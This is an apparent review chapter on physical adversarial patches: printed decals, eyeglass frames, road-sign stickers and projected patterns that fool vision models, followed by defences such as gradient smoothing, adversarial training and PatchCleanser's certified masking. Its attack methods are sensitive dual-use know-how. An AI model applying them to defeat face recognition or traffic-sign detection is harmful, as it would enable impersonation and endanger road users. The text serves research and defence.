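Penalties can steer a patch away from colours that print badly, but the attacker still doesn't know how a particular print will look on a particular day. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with that uncertainty by including printing and lighting among the random changes. One draw might subtract 0.08 from a pixel's red value to imitate a printing error, then dim the scene by 30%. A red value of 0.80 would reach the classifier as (0.80 − 0.08) × 0.7, or about 0.50. Shrestha and colleagues do this for their decals, randomly varying the ink, the paper's reflectance, glare and lighting.

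Simple formulas can miss some of the ways a printer alters an image. In *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) trained two neural networks to imitate printing and scanning, using 100 face images and scans of their printed versions. They used these simulators as extra random transformations in an attack on a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. The attack alters the whole image, so it isn't a patch. It is also unusually hard, because printing the altered image adds back the traces the classifier looks for.

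After printing and scanning, an ordinary iterative attack fooled the classifier on 10% of documents. Adding rotation, shifts, zoom and changes in brightness and contrast raised this to 25%, and adding the learned simulators raised it to 70%. But Purnekar and colleagues also raised the limit on changes to each pixel value, from 0.03 in the ordinary attack to 0.15 with the simple transformations and 0.4 with the simulators, so some of the improvement must come from the stronger pattern. The test also used only 20 documents, so 70% means 14 of them. Learned simulators look promising, but this test doesn't show how much they add by themselves.

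### Decals limited to measured inks

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether limiting an attacker to printable colours weakens the attack, using simulated aerial images with decals meant to make models miss a vehicle. They optimised one kind of decal with colours spaced evenly over the whole colour range, and another with inks taken from their measured gamut. They kept the other 17 recorded settings the same and ran each version three times from different random starts.

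These were segmentation models and object detectors, not image classifiers. An attack succeeded if the model missed a vehicle that it had found without a decal. The researchers subtracted the success rate of an unoptimised decal of the same size, because covering part of a roof can cause a miss by itself. The table shows this net success rate, averaged over the three runs, for models where the two kinds of decal clearly differed.

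| Model | Type | Evenly spaced colours | Measured inks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 48.2% | 60.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" | Segmentation from a written prompt | 22.7% | 10.8% |
| FCOS | Detection | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Net success rose on three of the six segmentation models with a fixed list of labels. On the other three, the difference was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Net success fell on CLIPSeg and on two of four detectors. The largest gain, on DeepLabv3-R101, calls for some caution because that model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal.

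Which colours the printer can make seems to matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are. The team used 11 more decals on SegFormer-B0 to test whether the gains came from duller colours pushing the optimiser towards broad patterns that survive at a distance. That doesn't seem to be the cause, because with eight inks, a palette as vivid as the evenly spaced colours worked about as well as the measured one. Changing the number of inks from 3 to 32 had no consistent effect. But three palettes that differed mainly in hue, with the same number of inks and similar lightness and vividness, gave raw success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Nobody has explained why the choice of colours matters, and each palette had only one run.

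Printability may still make the attack less effective, despite these results. Both kinds of decal already had to meet the detail limit and stay close to a plausible cargo marking. In a separate comparison on SegFormer-B0, the full set of constraints cut raw success from 4.2% to 0.1%. The main comparison was also entirely simulated. In the decal with evenly spaced colours, half of the colours were at least 8 units on the colour-difference scale from anything the printer could make, so a printed copy would look different from the version tested.

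### The printed decal

The team printed only the decal made from measured inks. They put small copies of it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without the decal, from distances scaled to match the simulated altitudes. Of 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the simulated range. The RetinaNet detector found the vehicle in all 21 photographs with the decal, so the attack never succeeded.

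Zero successes in 21 trials don't prove that the true rate is zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which 21 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The simulated rate for nearly overhead views was 12.1%, just under this limit, so the printed decal may have worked as well as the simulated one or not at all. The limit is also too low, because it treats the 21 pairs as independent when they came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise it to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that around 100 pairs would be needed to tell a rate of 12.1% from zero.

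The one success came from the three pairs they had excluded because the camera was too close. This fits the finding that decals work better at short range, but one success isn't enough to estimate a rate. The print test wasn't usable for the segmentation models, where the measured inks had helped most, because SegFormer-B0 outlined the model vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without a decal.

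### Optimising through a projector

Biton and colleagues avoid simulating the printer and camera by using a projector and a real camera during the optimisation. Their method, PAPLA, works with existing attacks on object detectors:

1. Project the current patch onto the object.
2. Photograph the scene.
3. Run the detector on the photograph.
4. Use the result to update the patch, and return to step 1.

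In the journal version of the paper, the loop also stops once the detector's confidence falls to a chosen level. Each step uses a photograph where an ordinary attack uses a digitally pasted image, so it includes the effects of colour errors, lighting and the camera's processing.

The team compared this with the usual method of designing a patch on a computer and then printing it. In their first tests, on five objects and two detectors, average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch pasted into the image and 0.90 with the same patch printed. Printing removed about three quarters of the effect. The table shows a later test on a potted plant. Lower confidence means a more successful attack.

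| Detector | No patch | Patch in the image file | Printed patch | Projected patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| RetinaNet | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SSD | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The printed patches had almost no effect, while the projected ones did better than the digital originals. But the printed and projected patches differed both in how the team computed them and in whether they were ink or light. A projector can brighten the object and spill light onto the area around it, and on average the projected patches altered the image about four times as much as the printed ones, measured by L2. Projecting a patch computed in the ordinary way would have separated the two effects, but the team did not report that test. Biton and his co-authors also do not describe correcting for their printer's colours, so a better-prepared sticker might have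 lost less of its effect.

To use a projector, the attacker needs a clear view of an object that stays still and has a surface to project on. Pale surfaces work best. The patch reduced the detector's confidence to zero on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% on a blue cup. In an outdoor test, the method made a detector miss a parked car and lowered its confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The same loop could in principle produce a sticker, but the attacker would need a new printout for every update, and the attacks in the first set of tests allowed up to 1,000 updates.

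## Tests on real objects

Physical tests are slow because someone has to print each pattern, attach it to an object and photograph it from many positions. Most tests cover only a few objects, so a success rate can come from dozens of photographs of a single sticker.

### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues tested their eyeglass frames on three of the paper's four authors. They printed each pattern on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents, cut it out and fixed it to a real pair of glasses. They attacked two face-recognition networks, one that could recognise 10 people and one that could recognise 143. The team had trained both to recognise the three wearers by adding a new final layer to a network that other researchers had trained on 2,622 celebrities.

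Each wearer posed for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. In the first session they wore no glasses, and the team used those pictures to compute the frames. In the other four they tried either to dodge recognition or to impersonate a randomly chosen person, with one session of each kind for each network. Glasses move a little on a face, so the program randomly shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees during the optimisation.

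| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

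The last column counts a photograph only if the network gave the target a probability above 85% for the smaller network or 90% for the larger one. The team chose these thresholds because, with them, the networks rarely made false matches and still accepted about 92% of genuine users.

Wearer C failed to dodge recognition by the smaller network in every photograph when he wore frames of the standard size, which cover about 6% of the picture. He was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training pictures, so the network had probably learned to associate glasses with him. Frames that covered 10% of the picture raised his success rate to 80%.

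The two low impersonation rates probably represent 5 of 31 and 6 of 37 photographs. Sharif and colleagues suggest that one success in six might be enough to get past a door that allows unlimited attempts, but that seems doubtful because both rates fell to zero when only confident matches counted. The Clive Owen result is also weak because a network trained to recognize ten people can give only nine wrong answers. If it had misidentified wearer C at random every time, it would have chosen Clive Owen in 11% of photographs.

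Both networks recognised all three people correctly without glasses, but the team reports no physical test with ordinary glasses or with frames in random colours. This matters most for dodging, because randomly coloured frames were enough to dodge recognition in several images in a separate digital test on Face++, a commercial face-recognition service. The high impersonation rates are better evidence that the computed pattern worked, especially on the network with 143 people.

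The conditions were also easy for the attacker. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. These conditions are fairly close to those of a camera at an office door, but not of one on a street. The team also impersonated people on Face++ without knowing its weights, using 25 to 134 queries on average, but never printed the frames used in that attack.

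### How the road-sign attack chooses its stickers

A camera in a car sees a road sign from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for these conditions. Their method minimises:

λ ‖M ⊙ δ‖ + NPS + E over x ∼ X of [ loss( f(x + T(M ⊙ δ)), target ) ]

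δ is the change to the sign's surface, and M is the mask that marks where stickers may go. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. NPS is the non-printability score. The last term is the average loss of the classifier f over a set X of pictures of the sign, and this loss is low when f gives the target label a high probability.

The alignment function T gives the stickers the same rotation, size and position as the sign in each picture. If the sign is tilted by 10 degrees and appears half as wide in one photograph, T tilts the stickers by 10 degrees and halves their width. Without this step, the stickers would be in different places on the sign from picture to picture, and nobody could reproduce the result with real stickers.

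The set X includes real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels, along with copies that the program crops, brightens or distorts at random. Athalye and colleagues used only simulated changes for their 3D-printed turtle. Eykholt and colleagues reasonably argue that simulation can miss subtle physical effects, but they report no attack computed without the real photographs, so it's unclear how much the photographs helped.

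The team noticed that the position of the stickers affected the success of the attack, and found good positions in two steps.

1. Let the mask cover the whole sign and compute a change with an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The result shows which areas the optimiser prefers to alter.
2. Draw a new mask over those areas, in a shape that resembles graffiti, and compute the final stickers with an L2 penalty.

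The L1 penalty is useful in the first step because it concentrates the change in a few pixels. Suppose that changing pixel A by one unit helps the attack three times as much as changing pixel B. A unit of change adds the same amount to the L1 penalty at either pixel, so the attacker should change only A. For a given L2 penalty, the attack works best if both pixels change, in the ratio 3 to 1. An L2 penalty would therefore leave a faint change over most of the sign, which is a poor guide to where a few stickers should go.

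### The lab and drive-by tests

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two sign classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, recognises 17 kinds of American road sign and is 91% accurate. They trained GTSRB-CNN on German signs, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones. It is 95.7% accurate. The attacker knew the weights of both networks.

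In the lab test, the team photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. A photograph counted as a success only if the classifier gave it the target label and had correctly labelled the clean sign from the same position. The second condition excluded errors that an awkward angle would have caused anyway.

In the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone in a car and filmed while driving straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, assuming that a real car would skip frames and take a majority vote. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

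They also tried stickers on two household objects with Inception v3, which they had not trained. All the rates below are targeted.

| Object and pattern | Classifier | Target label | Photographs from fixed positions | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
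| Stop sign, graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | no result |
| Right-turn sign, poster with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | no result |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
| Microwave oven, one sticker | Inception v3 | Phone | 9 of 10 (90%) | no result |
| Coffee mug, one sticker | Inception v3 | Cash machine | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | no result |

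These samples are small. If the 15 photographs behind the 80% were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 55% to 93%. By the same calculation, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of 80%, and the microwave's 9 out of 10 with rates from 60% to 98%. But the photographs weren't independent, because those in each row of the table show the same pattern on the same object. The graffiti stickers did much worse than the abstract ones on the same type of sign and the same classifier, so a third design could easily give a different rate.

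Some of the successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with the abstract stickers a 37% probability of being a speed limit sign and 31% of being a stop sign.

The drive-by rates come from two consecutive recordings of each sign. At a steady 20 mph, the drive takes less than nine seconds, so a phone that records 30 frames per second would supply only about 25 frames per drive if every tenth frame were classified. Neighbouring frames also look much alike. The classifier labelled the clean stop sign correctly in every frame, though, so the stickers caused the errors.

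A more serious limitation is that the team cropped every picture by hand before classifying it, to match the pictures they had used to compute the stickers. A car's software has to find the sign first and won't crop it so carefully. When the team cropped at random, with most of the sign still in view, the abstract stickers' average targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still gave a wrong label in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. Those figures matter too, because misreading a stop sign is dangerous whichever wrong label the classifier gives.

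### Does a change of distance defeat the attack?

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that such attacks pose little danger to a moving car. A pattern on a sign may fool a network at one distance, but the car's camera records the sign at many distances as the car approaches. If the network classifies the sign correctly in most frames, a majority vote will correct the rest.

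They supported this with patterns spread over the whole sign, not patches. They computed some patterns on YOLO, an object detector, and others on a sign classifier, then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They used YOLO to score all the photographs, including those of signs made to fool the classifier. The table shows how often YOLO found the stop sign for the two patterns whose results differ most clearly.

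| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unaltered signs | 65% | 28% |
| The same signs, many-step pattern made for YOLO | 29% | 27% |
| 30 other unaltered signs | 67% | 30% |
| The same signs, single-step pattern made for the classifier | 47% | 7% |

The results for the first pattern support the objection. It more than halved detections from close up and had almost no effect from further away, although YOLO found so few of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres that there were few detections left to prevent. The pattern made for the classifier worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues put this down to its coarser detail, which a camera can still pick up at a distance.

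They also printed larger signs, still smaller than real ones, and fixed them in turn to a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times, running YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one drive it labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and read it correctly in the others. The team thought this was more likely an ordinary detection error than an effect of the pattern.

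Lu and colleagues' objection holds for the patterns they tested, since none of their methods optimised for more than one view. It fits Kurakin's finding that printing destroys subtle changes, and the failure of single-image patches after a one-pixel shift. But Lu and colleagues also asked whether a pattern could work under most viewing conditions, and the road-sign stickers come closer to that than the group expected. The abstract stickers fooled LISA-CNN from every tested position between 5 and 40 feet. The graffiti stickers failed in four of the five photographs taken from 5 feet but succeeded in all seven taken from 15 feet or more, so they seem to have worked better from farther away.

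Eykholt and colleagues replied that the negative results concerned detectors, whereas they attacked classifiers. The distinction is fair, but it also shows how much the hand cropping helped. After cropping and resizing, the sign fills the classifier's input whether the camera is 5 feet away or 40, so distance makes the picture less sharp but doesn't make the sign smaller. A detector receives the whole scene, in which a distant sign is tiny. The sticker experiments therefore resolve the objection for a classifier that gets well-cropped pictures, but not for a complete car.

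### A phone app

In an early test, Brown and colleagues showed their printed toaster sticker to Demitasse, an image-recognition app for phones whose model they had not used to compute the patch. The sticker worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture, and it had to be larger than the one beside the banana in their well-known photograph.

They suggest that the sticker might have done better if they had optimised it for printing. The switch to an unfamiliar model is at least as likely an explanation, since targeted patches transfer poorly even without printing. They don't report how many times they tried the app or how often it gave the right answer. Their other physical evidence is photographs and a video of the sticker in various scenes, which show that it can work but not how often.

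### Commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is a much more systematic test of commercial products. The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 that display the road signs they recognise, and tested hiding attacks, which try to stop the car from noticing a sign. They computed the attacks on object detectors, so the results don't directly measure attacks on classifiers.

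The stickers came from three published methods, including a version of the one by Eykholt and colleagues. The researchers had to rebuild all three because none of the original teams had released their code. They computed each attack on two public detectors, which gave six sticker designs per sign. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs. This made five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the six designs. They drove each combination three times at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

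The stickers never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations, and in the other two they hid the stop sign in all three runs. In total, 6 of 90 runs succeeded, or 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations were on the same car, which still recognised every speed limit sign. One of the three methods had reportedly fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

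Three runs are too few to measure the success rate for any one combination. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures are compatible with a rate as high as 63%. The low overall rate is much more certain, and it agrees with the other evidence that patches transfer poorly.

Wang and colleagues also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there until they had passed its position.

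This memory makes it harder to hide a sign. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the stickers hide the sign 95% of the time. The car will miss the sign every time on only 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%, of approaches. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist. A fake sign with a 5% chance of being detected each time would be detected at least once on about 64% of approaches. When the researchers recalculated earlier results this way, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

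The same reasoning applies to the drive-by results. The abstract stickers failed to produce the target label in 15.2% of frames on LISA-CNN. Those frames would not change the result of a majority vote, but if the classifier labeled enough of them "stop", the car would keep the stop sign in memory until it had driven past.

But memory can't be the main reason the stickers failed in these tests. The one car without memory recognised the stop sign in all 18 of its runs with the stickers, and the car that the stickers fooled has memory. A simpler explanation is that stickers computed on public detectors rarely work on the models inside these cars.

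### Newer tests on signs

Two studies from 2025 tested sign classifiers again. In one, Etim and Szefer pasted black and white rectangles onto Street View pictures, because altering real signs could be dangerous or illegal. The test was digital, so it provides no evidence about printed patches, though parts of the paper read like a physical test. They tested only LISA-CNN, which classified most of the altered signs as "pedestrian crossing", whatever the original sign was. That seems to reflect the network more than the stickers, so the results provide little evidence about other classifiers.

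Ji and colleagues printed their edge patches. They photographed the signs in daylight from three distances, each at three angles within 15 degrees of straight on, and took 18 photographs of each kind of sign. They don't report the total number of photographs, but all four of their success rates are consistent with 180 photographs of ten kinds of sign. The success rate on the network they had attacked was 78.3%. It stayed about the same across the three angles but fell with distance. They think the small A4 prints may partly explain the fall, because they lose detail at shorter distances than full-size signs would.

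The researchers cropped each photograph before classifying it, as in the earlier road-sign study, so neither test can show what happens when software has to find the sign first.

### One patch from hundreds of positions

Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches from far more positions than the earlier studies did. They made a targeted patch for each of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They attached the printed patches and took about 305 photographs per object, or roughly 2,100 in all. The classifier, a vision transformer whose weights they had used to compute the patches, gave the target label in 45.3% of the photographs.

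They also used these photographs to check two ways of predicting physical success without printing anything. The simpler one tilts and resizes the patch in software and pastes it over a picture of the object. The other, AdvScene, builds a 3D model of the scene:

1. Photograph the clean object from many sides.
2. Reconstruct the scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a computer can draw from any position.
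3. Compute a patch for one view of the object.
4. Add blobs that reproduce the patch, and keep them attached to the object's surface.
5. Draw the scene from new positions and classify each picture.

The table compares both predictions with the real photographs.

| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
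| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Tests with the pasted patch predicted 59.9% success for close views from the side, but the printed patch almost never worked at those views. Many digital tests paste patches in a similar way, so they may overstate the danger from a sticker viewed at a steep angle.

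AdvScene did much better at short range but overestimated success beyond 3 metres by about 15 points or more. Yuan and Zhang report that its overall success rate is within 1 point of the real one, but this overstates its accuracy because errors in different rows partly cancel. They recognise the weakness at long range and base their main conclusions on nearer views.

At steep angles, the patches' success rate on real objects was 0.2% from under a metre but 66.9% from 1 to 3 metres, the highest rate in the table. Moving the camera back shouldn't make a patch seen from the side that much more effective. A likely explanation is that different objects dominate the two rows, in which case the table mixes the effect of the camera's position with differences between seven patches.

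The researchers then tested patches in simulation, using 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, each rendered from 2,457 views. Targeted patches on the everyday objects worked best near the view used to compute them and became much less effective as the camera moved away. Larger patches worked more often but failed at the same distances and angles. Without expectation over transformation (EOT), the patches hardly worked from new positions, and EOT that included only blur, noise and compression didn't help much.

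Changing the weight of the non-printability score (NPS) made little difference in these simulations. The simulated patches were never printed, so this result isn't evidence that the score is useless. The simulations also leave out changing light, weather and motion blur.

### Car wraps and shirts

In 2026, people promoted car wraps and shirts as protection from surveillance cameras. These products are meant to fool object detectors, and most of the evidence for them comes from their makers' demonstrations. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested a similar idea under more controlled conditions, using printed patterns meant to hide a car from an overhead camera. In image files, strips laid around the car worked best and lowered the detector's score for the presence of a vehicle by up to 85.5%. In print, a single large sheet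 on the roof worked better, which the researchers attribute to the sheet staying in view more consistently. On-screen results are therefore a poor guide even to which of two designs will work better outdoors.

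## Defences and what they guarantee

Researchers can judge a defence by attacking it or by proving that a class of attacks can't succeed. An attack gives only an upper limit on the defended classifier's accuracy, because a better attack might reduce that accuracy further. A proof gives a lower limit, which holds against any attacker who stays within the threat model.

### Darkening sharp detail

Computed patches usually contain sharper changes between neighbouring pixels than the rest of a photograph. Naseer and colleagues' defence, local gradients smoothing, searches for regions with such changes and weakens them before the image reaches the classifier.

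1. At every pixel, measure how sharply the image changes across and down. Rescale the results so that the sharpest change in the image is 1 and the weakest is 0, and call this value g.
2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Set g to zero in every block where its average is 0.1 or less.
3. Multiply each pixel by 1 − 2.3g, or by zero if that number is negative.

The "gradients" in the name are differences between neighbouring pixels, not the logit gradients that attackers use. A pixel with a g of 0.3 keeps 31% of its brightness, and one with a g above about 0.43 turns black, so the method darkens busy regions more than it smooths them.

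Local gradients smoothing raised Inception v3's accuracy from 11.0% to 70.9% against LaVAN patches of 42 by 42 pixels, and from 0.8% to 69.4% against 60 by 60 patches. It lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%. JPEG compression, a simpler way to remove fine detail, raised accuracy to only 45.0% against the smaller patch and lowered accuracy on clean images by a similar amount.

Digital watermarking, an older defence, uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to find the patch and masks it. Its accuracy on patched images was 67.7%, better than one would expect from the gradient maps of Karmon and colleagues, but its accuracy on clean images was only 52.8%. When an image has no patch, the defence tends to pick out the object itself.

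### Attacks that take the defence into account

All these patches were computed on the undefended classifier. An adaptive attack instead optimises the patch against the classifier and the defence together. Naseer and colleagues tried one that runs the defence normally but computes gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged. It succeeded on 18% of 1,000 images, compared with 88% without the defence.

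That attack relies on misleading gradients. Suppose a patch pixel has a value of 0.6 and a g of 0.1, so the classifier receives 0.6 × 0.77, or 0.46. The attacker brightens the pixel to 0.8, which makes it stand out more and raises g to 0.3. The classifier now receives 0.8 × 0.31, or 0.25, which is darker than before. An attacker who ignores the defence when computing gradients can't foresee this.

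In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues included the smoothing step in the gradient calculation. The table gives the defended classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet images with a patch in a corner.

| Patch size | Smoothing, ordinary attack | Smoothing, adaptive attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 by 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
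| 52 by 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 by 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Both defences collapsed, even though the attacker could use only the corners. Naseer's own adaptive test had been too weak to reveal the problem.

A patch can avoid the smoothing altogether if its pixel values change gradually. If neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.05 across and down, and the sharpest edge in the image has a strength of 1, then g is at most about 0.07. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the defence does not smooth the patch. A patch 42 pixels wide can still go from black to white and back within this limit. Attackers often favour smooth patterns for patches they plan to print, so some printed patches may partly evade this defence without being designed to. The nearly invisible patches of Dutta and Zhang evade defences that look for conspicuous regions for much the same reason.

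### Training on patches

A defender can also train the classifier on attacked images instead of altering the images it receives. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao and colleagues used training batches that were half clean images and half images with new patches computed against the current network. Some versions also searched for an effective position for the patch.

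The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy. "Under attack" means that the classifier was correct in all 33 attempts of the attack that tries four directions at each step. The attacker computed these patches on the trained network itself, so the test is adaptive.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | Road signs, clean | Road signs, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
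| Ordinary | 90.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| Patches of random noise | 90.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 20.1% |
| Computed patches, random position | 90.9% | 36.7% | 97.9% | 83.6% |
| Computed patches, one direction tried | 91.3% | 37.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| Computed patches, four directions tried | 91.2% | 54.9% | 97.3% | 89.4% |

Training on computed patches made classifiers much more resistant to patches without lowering their accuracy on clean images. Training against faint noise usually lowers clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to handle them doesn't interfere with ordinary classification.

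The position search may matter less than it appears to from the table. When the team placed the training patches at random but spent 50 steps on each instead of 25, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached 64.3%, higher than in any row above. The same change did not help on the road signs.

The 54.9% is also only an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack. The same network kept 75.6% accuracy against a shorter attack, with three attempts of 50 steps. A longer attack lowered this by about 20 points, so a better one might lower it further. The images were small, and the patch could not cover the centre.

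### Why a bounded region allows a proof

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence against patches, which checks every position where a patch of a given size might be. For each position, it lets every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the range of possible logits.

The calculation is easy for the earlier linear classifier with weights of size 0.4. A 3 by 3 patch on a grey image can reduce the correct label's lead by at most 1.8, so a lead of 2 will remain at least 0.2 whatever the patch contains. In a deep network, the calculated ranges widen with each layer and soon become too loose to prove much, unless training keeps them narrow. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reports that this method certified 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image and classified only 47.8% of clean images correctly. The method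 needed too much computation for ImageNet.

Later methods limited how much of the network a patch could affect. Derandomised smoothing, for example, classifies many small regions of the image separately and takes a vote. If a patch can touch only 4 of 49 regions, it can move at most four votes from the correct label to a rival. This narrows the lead by eight votes, so a lead of nine is safe. *PatchGuard* uses a network with small receptive fields and masks suspiciously strong features before adding up the evidence. It certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was only 54.6%, because small receptive fields leave out much of the context.

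### Two rounds of masking

Xiang and colleagues' defence, PatchCleanser, applies masks to the image itself, so it works with any classifier. If one mask hides the whole patch, none of the attacker's pixels remain, and the classifier receives exactly what it would have received from the clean image with the same mask. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the set of masks must include one that hides the whole patch for each possible location.

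For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each axis, they calculate the distance s between masks and the width m of each mask:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉, m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis, s is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The last mask moves back slightly to stay inside the image.

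| Mask starts at pixel | Hides patches that start at pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 32 |
| 33 | 33 to 65 |
| 66 | 66 to 98 |
| 99 | 99 to 131 |
| 132 | 132 to 164 |
| 160 | 160 to 192 |

A 32-pixel patch can't start beyond pixel 192, so the six mask positions cover every possible patch position along one axis. Using the same six positions for the rows gives 36 square masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

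PatchCleanser adds a second round because a simple vote among the 36 masked images would fail. For most patch positions, only one mask hides the whole patch, so "banana" could lose to "toaster" by 35 votes to 1.

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the majority label and every mask that gave a different answer.
3. Keep one of these dissenting masks in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If every answer matches the dissenting mask's label, return that label. If not, reject the mask and try the next one.
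4. If no dissenting mask passes, return the majority label.

Suppose the patch makes the classifier output "toaster" under 34 masks and "lemon" under one, while the mask that hides the patch gives "banana". When PatchCleanser tests the "lemon" mask, one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the output to "banana", so PatchCleanser rejects "lemon". When it tests the "banana" mask, the patch is already hidden, so each second mask covers only a little more of a clean picture. If the output remains "banana" under all 36 second masks, PatchCleanser returns "banana".

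### The certification test and its proof

To certify a test image, the defender classifies the clean version under every pair of masks and checks each result against the correct label. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 cases in which both masks are the same, for a total of 666 masked images. If every result is correct, no patch that fits the threat model can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label for that image.

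The proof checks the three ways in which the procedure can return an answer.

- *All first-round answers agree.* One of the masks hides the patch, and the test has shown that the classifier is right under that mask. If all the answers agree, they must therefore all be right.
- *A dissenting mask passes the second round.* One of its second masks hides the patch, and the test has shown that the answer for that pair is right. The mask passes only if all its answers agree, so its label must be right.
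- *No dissenting mask passes.* If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would be a dissenter with the correct label. The test has shown that all its second-round answers are right, so it would have passed. The majority must therefore be right.

The argument does not depend on how the attacker computed the patch, so it holds even if the attacker knows the classifier's weights and the defence. An image that fails the test may still be safe.

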